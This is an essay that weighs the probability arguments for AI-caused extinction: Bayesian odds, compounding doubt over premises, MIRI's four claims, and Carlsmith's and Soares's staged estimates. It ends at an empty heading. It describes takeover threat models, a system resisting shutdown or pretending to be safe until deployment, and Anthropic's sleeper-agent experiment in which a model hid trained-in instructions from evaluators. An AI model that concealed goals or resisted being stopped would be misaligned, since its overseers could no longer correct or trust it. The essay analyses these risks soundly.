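# How much confidence can arguments for AI catastrophe justify? Uncertain premises and the record of failed alignment proposals

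## The claim of near-certain catastrophe and the tools for judging it

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm. One branch deals with the most extreme outcome, in which AI systems cause human extinction or permanently take control of the world from people. Researchers disagree enormously about how likely this is. Many put the probability at around 10%, while a small group thinks the outcome is nearly certain if anyone builds far more capable systems with today's methods. This group's reasoning has itself become disputed, because near-certainty about an unprecedented event needs unusually strong support.

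### The book, the review and the reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the near-certain view for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit of which Soares is president. They argue, as the title says, that if anyone builds an AI much more capable than people, everyone will die. Companies train AI systems on data and rewards rather than programming their goals directly, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour while a system is weak. Once a system becomes much more capable than people, they argue, it will pursue whatever goals it picked up, and people will be in its way and unable to stop it.

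A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and disagreed. He multiplied estimates for five stages to reach a 2.6% probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. He put the probability that people misuse AI to the same effect at about 8%. He considered the 2.6% risk shockingly high, worse than the risk of dying in a car accident, and wanted the world to do far more about it.

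Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, then answered the review in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Much of his reply concerns the charge that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident. He writes that their book defends the claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, but not the claim that readers should be more than 90% confident of this. He shares their pessimism, which he says came from years of looking for solutions and finding none. But he thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares has probably made an error, since no single book on such a contested subject should leave anyone extremely confident.

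It is fair to separate a thesis from the confidence it deserves, but doing so helps the book less than Harms would like. He also reports that Yudkowsky and Soares describe the title thesis as "an easy call", which is itself a claim about how strong the evidence is. Bentham's Bulldog objects to that claim.

The 99% figure often associated with Yudkowsky is Harms's guess at the probability Yudkowsky would assign to catastrophe, given that somebody builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky declines to give numbers, but the figure is still useful as a definite value for "nearly certain".

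In this debate, a superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, and an alignment proposal is a stated method for doing so. The most familiar is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and further training makes the highly rated kinds more frequent. Developers have used it on chatbots for years. But no superintelligence exists, so this and every other proposal for aligning one remains untested, whatever people have argued on paper or tried on weaker systems. Bentham's Bulldog takes the good behavior of present systems as a sign that present training methods will probably be enough, while Harms thinks these systems mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real damage when they go wrong.

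### Catastrophe if somebody builds it, and catastrophe overall

The book's thesis begins with "if", so it concerns a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Suppose a person thinks catastrophe is 99% likely if somebody builds a superintelligence with present methods, and thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody will. Her overall probability of catastrophe from this source is 0.99 × 0.60, or about 59%. If governments then agreed on a ban and she lowered the 60% to 10%, the overall figure would drop to about 10%, though her opinion of the technology had not changed. Harms insists on this distinction and dislikes single overall numbers because they obscure it. The authors regard their title thesis as easy to judge and the question of whether humanity will soon build superintelligence as hard, and they hope a global ban will keep the "if" from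 coming true.

The correction can also be small. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% is an overall figure that includes a 10% chance that nobody ever builds the dangerous kind of system. Dividing 2.6% by 0.9 gives about a 2.9% chance of catastrophe if somebody does, so hardly any of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares comes from whether the estimate assumes that such a system is built.

Estimates by individual researchers mix the two kinds of probability. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all* (2026) gives two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three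 years if neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown intervenes. Comparing Williams's figure with Hubinger's requires knowing how probable Williams thinks regulation or a slowdown is. Soares told Scripps News, for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that the death of everyone on the planet is "the most likely outcome". That sounds like an overall judgment, but it is a much weaker claim than 99%, because the most likely of several outcomes can have a probability of 50% or less.

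Surveys generally ask for the overall figure. The most recent large one is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It collected answers in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three wordings of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey of May and June 2026, asked about a less severe outcome,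 an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an outstanding record) gave 70%. Those figures are no guide to the probability of extinction, on which superforecasters and subject experts differed by about a factor of ten in an earlier tournament, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among 1,321 human researchers in 2023.

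A median of 10% overall is compatible with near-certainty about the conditional only if superintelligence will almost certainly never arrive, and the surveyed researchers do not think so. Portfolio gives their median answer as an even chance by 2042 that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. If that roughly counts as superintelligence, a person who held both median opinions would put the probability of catastrophe, given such machines, at no more than 10% divided by 50%, or 20%. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of all occupations instead, the even-odds date moved out to 2098, but the ceiling is still 20%, because the chance of the machines arriving at some time is still at least one half. This estimate is crude, because the two medians need not belong to any one respondent and "with present methods" is a narrower condition than the survey's. It does suggest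 that the typical researcher in the sample is far from Yudkowsky and Soares on the conditional question too.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

We need a rule for how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence, because counting opinions can't settle which of them the evidence supports. The standard rule is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 99% is odds of 99 to 1. A person's credence is the probability she gives to a claim; her credence before she takes a piece of evidence into account is her prior, and her credence afterwards is her posterior. The rule is then a single multiplication:

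posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

In a hypothetical district, one well in five carries harmful bacteria. A test strip turns blue in 90% of the contaminated wells and 15% of the clean ones. A farmer tests his well and the strip turns blue. His prior odds of contamination were 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 90/15 = 6, so his posterior odds are 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. Counting wells gives the same answer. Of 100 wells, 20 are contaminated and 18 of those turn the strip blue, while 80 are clean and 12 of those do. So 18 of the 30 wells that turn the strip blue are contaminated, or 60%. If a second strip also turns blue, and its errors are independent of the first strip's, the farmer multiplies the odds by 6 again and gets 9 to 1, or 90%.

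Evidence counts only through the likelihood ratio, so a blue strip would be worthless if clean wells produced it as often as contaminated ones. The language models' answers come close to this case. Kauk notes that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or the like, and warns that the answers probably echo published human estimates. Models that had absorbed those estimates would give about 10% whether the true danger was large or small, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement would be close to 1.

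The same evidence also leads people with different priors to different conclusions. As an illustration, a persuasive book for a thesis might be ten times as likely to exist if the thesis is true as if it is false. A reader who starts at 1% then ends at about 9%, one who starts at 10% ends at about 53%, and one who starts at 50% ends at about 91%. All three have responded correctly to the evidence. Harms's remark that a lay reader should not finish the book extremely confident fits this arithmetic.

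### Two meanings of "confident", and the price of 99%

People call a credence confident in two senses, and the dispute about who is overconfident mixes them up. A credence can be confident because it is near 0 or 1, or because it is far from the person's prior, which means the person has relied heavily on evidence. It can be confident in one sense but not the other. Almost everyone is 99.9% sure that tomorrow's bus will not turn into a swan, without having any evidence about that particular bus. Someone who moves from one in a million to 50% ends up midway between 0 and 1, but has relied on evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million.

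Harms remarks that the book's authors are arguably less confident than Bentham's Bulldog. This could be right in the first sense, distance from even odds. A person who puts catastrophe at 95% has odds of 19 to 1 in favour, while Bentham's Bulldog's 2.9% is about 34 to 1 against. In the second sense, the strength of evidence needed to move from a prior, the comparison depends on the prior. From a prior of 50%, reaching 2.9% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 34 against catastrophe, while reaching 95% takes a ratio of only 19 in favour. From a prior of 10%, the ratios are about 4 against and 171 in favour. Neither side can show that the other is overconfident in this sense without saying what prior a reasonable person would begin with. Harms is right that Bentham's Bulldog does not know the priors and experiences behind the authors' pessimism, but readers of the book do not know them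 either and have to use their own.

The ratios needed to end at even odds, at 90% and at 99% are as follows.

| Prior | Prior odds | Ratio needed for 50% | Ratio needed for 90% | Ratio needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 99 | 891 | 9,801 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 9 | 81 | 891 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 | 9 | 99 |

Each entry is the target odds divided by the prior odds, so the top right one is 99 ÷ (1/99) = 9,801. If the test strips make independent mistakes, reaching 99% takes six blue strips from a prior of 1%, four from 10% and three from 50%. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the requirement by eleven whatever the prior, so defending "almost certainly" takes much stronger evidence than defending "very probably".

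A ratio in the thousands is not absurd in itself. Someone who reads in the newspaper that a particular ticket won a lottery of ten million tickets goes from giving it a one in ten million chance to being nearly certain that it won. If the paper misprints one result in a hundred, and a misprint is equally likely to show any other number, the ratio is about a billion. People accept evidence this strong every day, and they can rely on it because they know roughly how often newspapers make such mistakes and because a mistake would hardly ever produce that particular number.

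Nobody has a comparable error rate for the book's thesis, but the table shows how low it would have to be. Evidence can't be more than 100% probable if the thesis is true, so a ratio of 891 requires that the same evidence, including the arguments and the years of failed proposals, would turn up at most once in 891 cases if the thesis were false. If the true rate is one in 100, which would already be impressive for reasoning about a machine that does not exist, the ratio is at most 100. Someone who began at 50% could then reach at most about 99%, someone who began at 10% about 92%, and someone who began at 1% about 50%.

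## How doubt accumulates along a chain of premises

The case for near-certain catastrophe depends on several premises, and someone who accepts all of them will usually have a little doubt about each. How confident they should be in the conclusion depends on how those doubts combine.

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives this example: if it rains tomorrow, I will get wet; it will rain tomorrow; therefore I will get wet. The argument is valid, but anyone unsure about the rain should usually be unsure about getting wet too. Even in a valid argument, the conclusion can be less probable than each of its premises.

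### Multiplying and adding

The probability that several claims are all true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If there is a 70% chance of rain, and a walker has an 80% chance of getting wet when it rains, the chance that it rains and he gets wet is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%.

Arguments about AI usually have more than two premises. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to identify the arguments about AI's risks and effects that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, and the median argument had five premises. Suppose someone gives each of five premises a 90% probability. If the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of some doesn't change the probability of the others, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

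Premises about AI are rarely independent, so the probability that they are all true depends on how they are related. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures and five premises, each false in ten of those futures. If all five are false in the same ten, they are all true in the other 90, and their joint probability is 90%. If each is false in a different ten, they are all true in only 50, and their joint probability is 50%. Without information about the overlap, we can say only that the joint probability is between 50% and 90%.

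This range applies only when the five 90% figures are separate judgments, each made without assuming the other premises. If each figure already assumes that the earlier premises are true, the figures account for any dependence between them, and the probability that all five premises are true is 59%.

The lower limit of 50% is an instance of a general theorem. The encyclopedia credits it first to Patrick Suppes in 1966, and the logician Ernest Adams made it central to his work on probability. Call the probability that a claim is false its uncertainty. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises, because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the same sum. In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, Adams and Levine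 add a partial converse: if the argument needs every one of its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as large as the full sum. So if an argument needs all ten of its premises and each has 10% uncertainty, the probability of its conclusion could be as low as zero. In *Degradation in Probability Logic*, Wallmann and Kleiter study the same problem in arguments with three or more premises, where additional premises widen the range of probabilities the conclusion could have.

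For five independent premises to be jointly 95% probable, each needs a probability of about 99.0%, and for them to be jointly 99% probable, each needs about 99.8%. These requirements hardly rise if we don't know how the premises depend on one another, because when doubts are this small, adding them gives almost the same total doubt as multiplying the probabilities. A probability of 99.8% is odds of 499 to 1, so a person who began at even odds on each premise would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 500 for each.

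An argument can accumulate less doubt if it does not need all its premises. Adams and Levine describe a telephone survey of 1,000 people, 629 of whom say that they are Democrats. The conclusion "exactly 629 are Democrats" follows from the 1,000 reports taken together. If each report has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the uncertainties add up to 100% and the theorem guarantees nothing. The conclusion "at least 600 are Democrats" is much safer, because it can be false only if at least 30 of the 629 reports are wrong. A refined version of the theorem limits this conclusion's uncertainty to 629 × 0.1% ÷ 30, or about 2%, even if the errors are related.

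### The conclusion may be true anyway

All these calculations give a minimum probability for the conclusion, because it could be true even if a premise is false. The walker who has a 56% chance of being caught in the rain might also get wet on a dry day. If a garden sprinkler would soak him on a third of dry days, his total chance of getting wet is 56% plus a third of the 30% chance of a dry day, or 66%.

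A person who thinks there is a 59% chance that all five premises of an argument for catastrophe are true can consistently give catastrophe a higher probability, because it could come about by another route, such as the deliberate misuse that Harms brings up in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. But to get from 59% to 99%, she would have to think catastrophe about 98% likely even if at least one premise were false, and her confidence would then depend very little on the argument.

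### An author who expects mistakes

In 1965, the philosopher David Makinson described a puzzle about accumulated doubt. An author has checked every statement in her new book and believes each one. But readers have found mistakes in all her earlier books, so she writes in the preface that this one surely contains mistakes too. She seems to believe every statement in the book and also that at least one of them is false. These beliefs can't all be true, yet she seems reasonable in holding them.

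The usual probabilistic reply is that the problem comes from treating belief as all or nothing. Suppose the book contains 300 independent statements and she is 99% sure of each. The probability that all 300 are true is about 5%, so she should be about 95% sure that the book contains a mistake. These degrees of confidence are consistent, as long as she doesn't conclude from being sure of each statement that she can be sure of all of them.

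A reader who agrees with each step of an argument for catastrophe may be tempted to feel as sure of the conclusion as she did of each step. Makinson's author has reason to expect an error somewhere in her book, but the comparison with her casts only limited doubt on the argument. Five premises are far fewer than 300 statements, and most mistakes in a book don't affect its main thesis. A wrong date in chapter three of a history of the First World War doesn't undermine its explanation of the war's causes. Makinson's author would need to look at where errors tend to fall before doubting her central claim.

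David Hume raised a more radical worry in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He argued that someone who has finished a proof should lower his confidence in it a little because he has made mistakes before. But his estimate of how often he makes mistakes might also be wrong, so he should lower his confidence again. Hume argued that this process has no end, and that if people really followed it they would lose all confidence in everything.

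One can accept the first reduction without accepting the rest. Suppose an accountant thinks that 2% of her calculations contain an error. On reflection, she thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The average is still 2%, so her confidence in the next calculation should stay at 98%. Doubt about the estimate lowers her confidence only if she has reason to think 2% was too low. Even if every round of checking lowered her confidence, the total reduction need not be large. Reductions of one percentage point, then a tenth of a point, then a hundredth, and so on forever, add up to about 1.1 points.

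Hume's argument also applies equally to all reasoning, including that of people who think AI will probably be safe, so it can't favour either side. The first reduction is still worth making, because some people know roughly how often they have been wrong in similar work.

### When a long chain deserves confidence

A chain of facts can give high confidence if each fact can be checked well enough and the step from the facts to the conclusion is just as secure. If twenty steps each have a 99.9% probability, they are jointly at least 98% probable, whether or not they are independent. This is why people rely on long proofs and audited accounts. A second accountant can add up the same invoices, and a reader of a proof can test each line against the lines before it, so their checks cover the reasoning as well as the starting points.

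Even 99.9% confidence in each step is too low for very long chains. A thousand independent steps would have only a 37% chance of all being right, and raising that to 99% would take about 99.999% confidence per step. Expert readers sometimes miss errors. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake that Kempe could not repair. The theorem was true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed in 1976 with the help of a computer. Kempe's readers had been too confident in his proof but right about its conclusion, which is possible because the chance that every step is right is only a lower bound on the chance that the conclusion is true.

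In a later case, Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that the way greengrocers pile oranges is the densest way to stack equal spheres. A panel of referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but they had been unable to check all of the computer calculations. Hales thought this was not enough, so he led a project to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check every logical step. His team finished in 2014. These cases are famous, so we can't infer from them what fraction of published proofs contain serious errors. But the Hales case shows that a group of specialists needed years to reach 99% certainty on a question where every step was open to inspection.

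### Sorting MIRI's four claims

Only some of the argument for AI catastrophe can be inspected in this way. MIRI's *The Problem* is useful for identifying which parts can, because it sets out the institute's case as four claims with supporting evidence. It claims that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence will very probably show goal-oriented behaviour, that it will very probably pursue the wrong goals, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

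MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. If superintelligence were certain to arrive and these four claims were the only route to extinction, each claim would need a probability of about 97.4%, given the ones before it, for the probability of extinction to reach even 90%. The table sorts some of the main support for each claim by how a reader could check it.

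| Claim | Observed facts | Results on AI systems | Inference to systems that do not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling at human level | Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire | AlphaGo Zero passed every human Go player after three days of training | AI that matches people generally will soon surpass them in science, economics and war |
| Goal-oriented behaviour | Companies want AI that can finish long, difficult tasks | The chess program Stockfish changes its plans but never its aim of winning | A superintelligence will hold to some outcome and treat interference as an obstacle |
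| Wrong goals | Evolution favoured reproduction but gave people a taste for sugar that now harms them | A model with secret instructions from training hid them from evaluators | Training will produce unintended goals that good behaviour conceals |
| Lethality | People got rid of most working horses once they had cars | Chess programs easily beat the best human players | A superintelligence will want the resources people live on and be able to take them |

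Most entries in the two middle columns are easy to check, and a reader who checks them will probably find little to dispute. But the argument works only if the entries in the last column have high probabilities.

The inference under the first claim is easiest to accept in a weak form. Human brains are limited by things like the width of the birth canal, and it would be a strange coincidence if machines had exactly the same limit. Someone could reasonably give this weak form a probability of 95% or more. The stronger version, in which AI quickly pulls far ahead in every field, needs more evidence than Go can provide. Go has fixed rules, and AlphaGo Zero could play itself as often as its computers allowed, with a definite result after each game. A new drug takes months or years to test. MIRI acknowledges this, noting that a car that drives a hundred times faster doesn't make the weekly shopping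 a hundred times quicker. It answers that a fast enough mind would need fewer tests because it would plan carefully, as the designers of space probes do. That may well be right, but it is a further inference about a machine that nobody has studied.

The second claim depends on what kind of persistence difficult tasks require. MIRI defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome, and says this is essentially the same as solving problems over a long period. It cites OpenAI's 2024 model o1 as planning more and acting more tenaciously than its predecessors. But an AI system would also be tenacious if it worked around every difficulty in building a bridge, then stopped without resistance when the client cancelled the project. The danger requires a system that would also work around the client's decision to cancel. A sufficiently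 capable system with the first kind of persistence may also have the second, and MIRI gives a reason to think so, since a system can't finish its task if someone switches it off. But a model's persistence at its assigned tasks isn't enough to show that it would also resist being stopped.

The third claim has the most direct experimental support, but the evidence still falls well short of establishing it. In *Sleeper Agents*, the experiment with secret instructions published in January 2024, Anthropic researchers put the hidden behaviour into the model themselves. This is good evidence that a model can hide a purpose from its evaluators, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training would create one. For that, MIRI relies on the analogy to evolution and an argument about testing. It argues that a sufficiently intelligent system with bad goals would behave well until it had a real chance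 to take over, so good behaviour in tests can't establish that its goals are good. Any theory linking behaviour in training to behaviour with real power could, on this argument, be tested only once, when failure would be fatal.

If that is right, it weakens confidence that present methods will work, but it also makes a confident prediction of their failure hard to test. No experiment on weaker systems could show what a superintelligence's goals would be, so a 97% probability for the third claim would have to come from theory and analogy. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* makes a similar inference about systems more capable than any that existed when it was written. It predicts that dangerous goals would result from the abilities needed for years of novel scientific work, combined with the imprecision of training on behaviour.

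For the fourth claim, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people, so that each week contains about two hundred years of thought. If such a nation wanted people out of the way, it's hard to see how they would survive. It's less certain that the nation would want this. MIRI says that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and fewer rivals, which is plausible for a system that pursues its goal without limit. The fourth claim therefore depends largely on the second and third, and someone who doubts that AI would pursue goals this way should be less confident in all three.

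### Checking facts and checking inferences

Suppose an argument rests on ten facts, each 99.9% probable, and one inference that is 70% probable if the facts are right. The whole argument then has a probability of about 69.3%. If a reader checks the ten facts until no doubt remains about any of them, she may feel much surer of the conclusion, but its probability rises only to 70%.

The same gap can be easy to miss when a premise rests on expert opinion. In July 2023 OpenAI wrote that its current techniques for aligning AI would not scale to superintelligence, and MIRI quotes the statement to support its third claim. Anyone can confirm that OpenAI wrote this, but that doesn't establish whether the prediction is right.

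People who argue about AI in public seem to disagree more about inferences than about facts. When Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, current facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were settled. Causal claims accounted for 40.1% of root disagreements and forecasts for 25.7%. Across the whole set of podcast arguments, speakers also left about a third of their causal claims unstated, compared with about a tenth of their factual ones, so a listener who checks only the stated claims will miss many of those that matter most. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the podcast's guests are not a random sample of researchers and because language models sorted the claims and filled in the unstated premises, but the difference between facts and causal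 claims is large.

One of the study's examples contrasts Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the dangers are manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. LeCun points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy replies that nobody gets a second chance after extinction. They could agree on both facts and still disagree about whether the history of countermeasures applies to a failure that nobody survives.

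We can sometimes be very confident about things nobody has observed. Engineers are nearly certain that a well-designed bridge will stand before anyone builds it, because the same theory has been right about thousands of other bridges. Neither side has a record like that for superintelligence. MIRI replies that uncertainty about details doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely. A person who buys a lottery ticket doesn't know which number will win but should still be almost sure of losing, and MIRI argues that most of the goals a superintelligence might have would likewise turn out badly for humanity. The reasoning works for lotteries because the buyer knows how many tickets there are and that each has the same chance. To apply it to AI, we would need to know how often the kind of training companies use would produce a goal that people could survive, and nobody has been able to determine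 that.

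## Dividing the argument into stages: how estimates come out too low or too high

Two well-known low estimates of AI risk come from splitting the argument into stages, giving each stage a probability and multiplying. Soares and Harms think the method is partly to blame for the low results, an error that MIRI has called the multiple-stage fallacy for ten years. People do make this error, but they also make the opposite one, and the only way to tell which one has affected a given estimate is to check the probability given to each stage.

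### Two estimates, line by line

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070 and so cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the loss of most of the potential value of humanity's future. It divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

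| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand how to gain power, and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
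| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total most. Carlsmith doubts the third premise partly because training hard against observable power-seeking may do much to prevent it. A system might pretend to be safe until people deploy it, but he considers that a fairly specific behaviour and expects developers to watch for it. On the fifth premise, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage, the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the disempowerment of all humanity. He has 20% doubt about incentives because collections of specialised systems that don't plan in the dangerous sense may do most of the work.

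He treats the numbers as rough. When he tried lower and higher values, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI can hardly explain the whole increase, because certainty about the first premise would raise the product only to 7.9%, so he had probably become more pessimistic about a later premise too. The 7.9% is also the fairest figure to compare with Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional thesis.

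*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes Bentham's Bulldog's estimate stage by stage. He gives a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, and a 30% chance that more sophisticated methods then fail. If both fail, he gives a 40% chance that people don't shut the systems down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that the systems can then kill or disempower everyone. Multiplying the stages in order gives 90%, 27%, 8.1%, 3.2% and 2.6%. The two alignment stages lower the estimate most, and without them it would be 29%.

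### Three ways to get a number that is too low

Yudkowsky's example of the fallacy is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump's win can't prove that 2% was unreasonable, but Yudkowsky thought the method had gone wrong for three reasons, which Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). People don't revise the later probabilities enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes any outcome look unlikely.

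The product rule holds for any set of events. Estimates go wrong when people put inaccurate probabilities into it or treat an optional stage as necessary.

Failing to revise the later numbers can change the total a lot. Bentham's Bulldog gives ordinary training a 70% chance of working, and gives more sophisticated methods the same 70% chance if ordinary training fails. Suppose there are 600 equally likely futures. In 400 of them alignment is easy, and each approach works 95% of the time. In the other 200 it is hard, and each works 20% of the time. Someone who doesn't know which kind of future she is in should give each approach a 70% chance. But ordinary training fails in 20 of the easy futures and 160 of the hard ones. So if it fails, alignment is probably hard, and the sophisticated methods work in only 51 of those 180 futures, or 28%. Replacing the second 70% with 28% raises Bentham's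 Bulldog's total from 2.6% to 6.2%.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that he has allowed for this, because each of his probabilities already assumes that the earlier safeguards failed. That could be true, but only if he would have given the sophisticated methods more than 70%, say 90%, before imagining that ordinary training had failed. Harms suspects that he adjusted his estimates too little, because he also appeals to "the outside view on each step", meaning general experience of similar cases. Harms argues that someone deep inside a specific imagined future can't fall back on general experience for the next step.

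Harms's illustration shows how the same mistake can make catastrophe look too likely. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity must survive it every year from 2026 on. Someone who knows nothing special about 2093 might think 99% a reasonable chance of surviving that year. Giving every year the same chance implies a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 37%. But the yearly risks aren't independent. Suppose the yearly risk is either 2% or zero, with equal probability. The risk in the first year is still 1%. By 2093, 67 safe years would have made the zero-risk case much more likely, so the risk for that year would be only 0.4%. The total risk over the century is 43%. A person who thinks the century carries a 10% risk needs an average yearly risk of about 0.1%, and hardly anyone has an intuitive sense of the difference between 99% and 99.9%.

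A staged estimate also leaves out any route that skips a stage. Bentham's Bulldog gives misuse a separate 8%, and adding it makes his probability of catastrophe roughly four times the staged figure. Harms adds that one rogue system among many safe ones might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill everyone, and that people might gradually lose control as AI systems outcompete them. Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two to his 5% estimate to cover power-seeking scenarios in which at least one of his six premises is false, such as people deploying a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity.

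Shading probabilities toward the middle distorts the result most when an argument has many stages. If someone thinks each of six stages is 90% likely, she should put the whole chain at 53%. If she lowers each estimate to 80% to avoid sounding overconfident, she gets 26%. Random errors would partly cancel, but these accumulate because caution lowers every estimate.

### Where Soares and Carlsmith disagree

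In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares offers the rule of thumb that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain by giving each of n steps a middling probability will end up with an overall estimate near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares fears that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

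Carlsmith's appendix restates the argument with three premises instead of six, which partly tests whether the number of steps determines the estimate. If it did, the shorter version should have raised the estimate about eightfold, but it stayed at about 5%. The test is weak, though, because Carlsmith tried to keep his versions consistent and admits that he had got used to thinking in six premises.

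Soares gave his own numbers for the three-premise version, so we can see where he and Carlsmith differ. The last column replaces one of Carlsmith's numbers with Soares's and keeps the other two.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares | Total after changing only this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build the dangerous kind of system | 65% | 85% | 6% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 12% |
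| Unsafe systems in use cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 22% |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | |

Timing explains little of the difference between Soares and Carlsmith, who disagree most about what happens once unsafe systems are in use. Soares thinks few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so he expects few useful warnings. He expects society to waste any that do come, as he thinks it wasted the coronavirus's warning about pandemics. Carlsmith answers that the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island are instructive too. He can easily imagine an AI disaster that killed 50 million people leading to research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares grants that such a disaster might change minds, but thinks the range of AI abilities that would produce one is too narrow to hit.

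Their disagreement about the second premise is also about facts. Soares thinks the premise would hold even if alignment weren't extraordinarily difficult, as long as solving it took longer than the time between one team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. Carlsmith expects researchers to have years to work with systems similar enough for them to learn about the real problem.

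Carlsmith partly accepted the criticism about updating. He said he had been thinking of revising his fifth premise, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage may be more likely to end in full disempowerment than he had allowed.

Soares also estimated the six-premise version himself. He quickly chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%, compared with 77% for three premises. He had predicted that the longer list would give a lower number, and took the result as evidence that he too was underrating the later stages. If so, the effect was modest. Doubling the number of premises cut his odds of catastrophe by a factor of about 1.5, while his odds and Carlsmith's differ by a factor of about 70. Most of that difference must come from their beliefs about AI and institutions.

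The same six premises can produce high estimates when other people assign the probabilities. The report's other reviewers gave overall estimates ranging from 0.00002% to 65%.

### The defence of staged estimates

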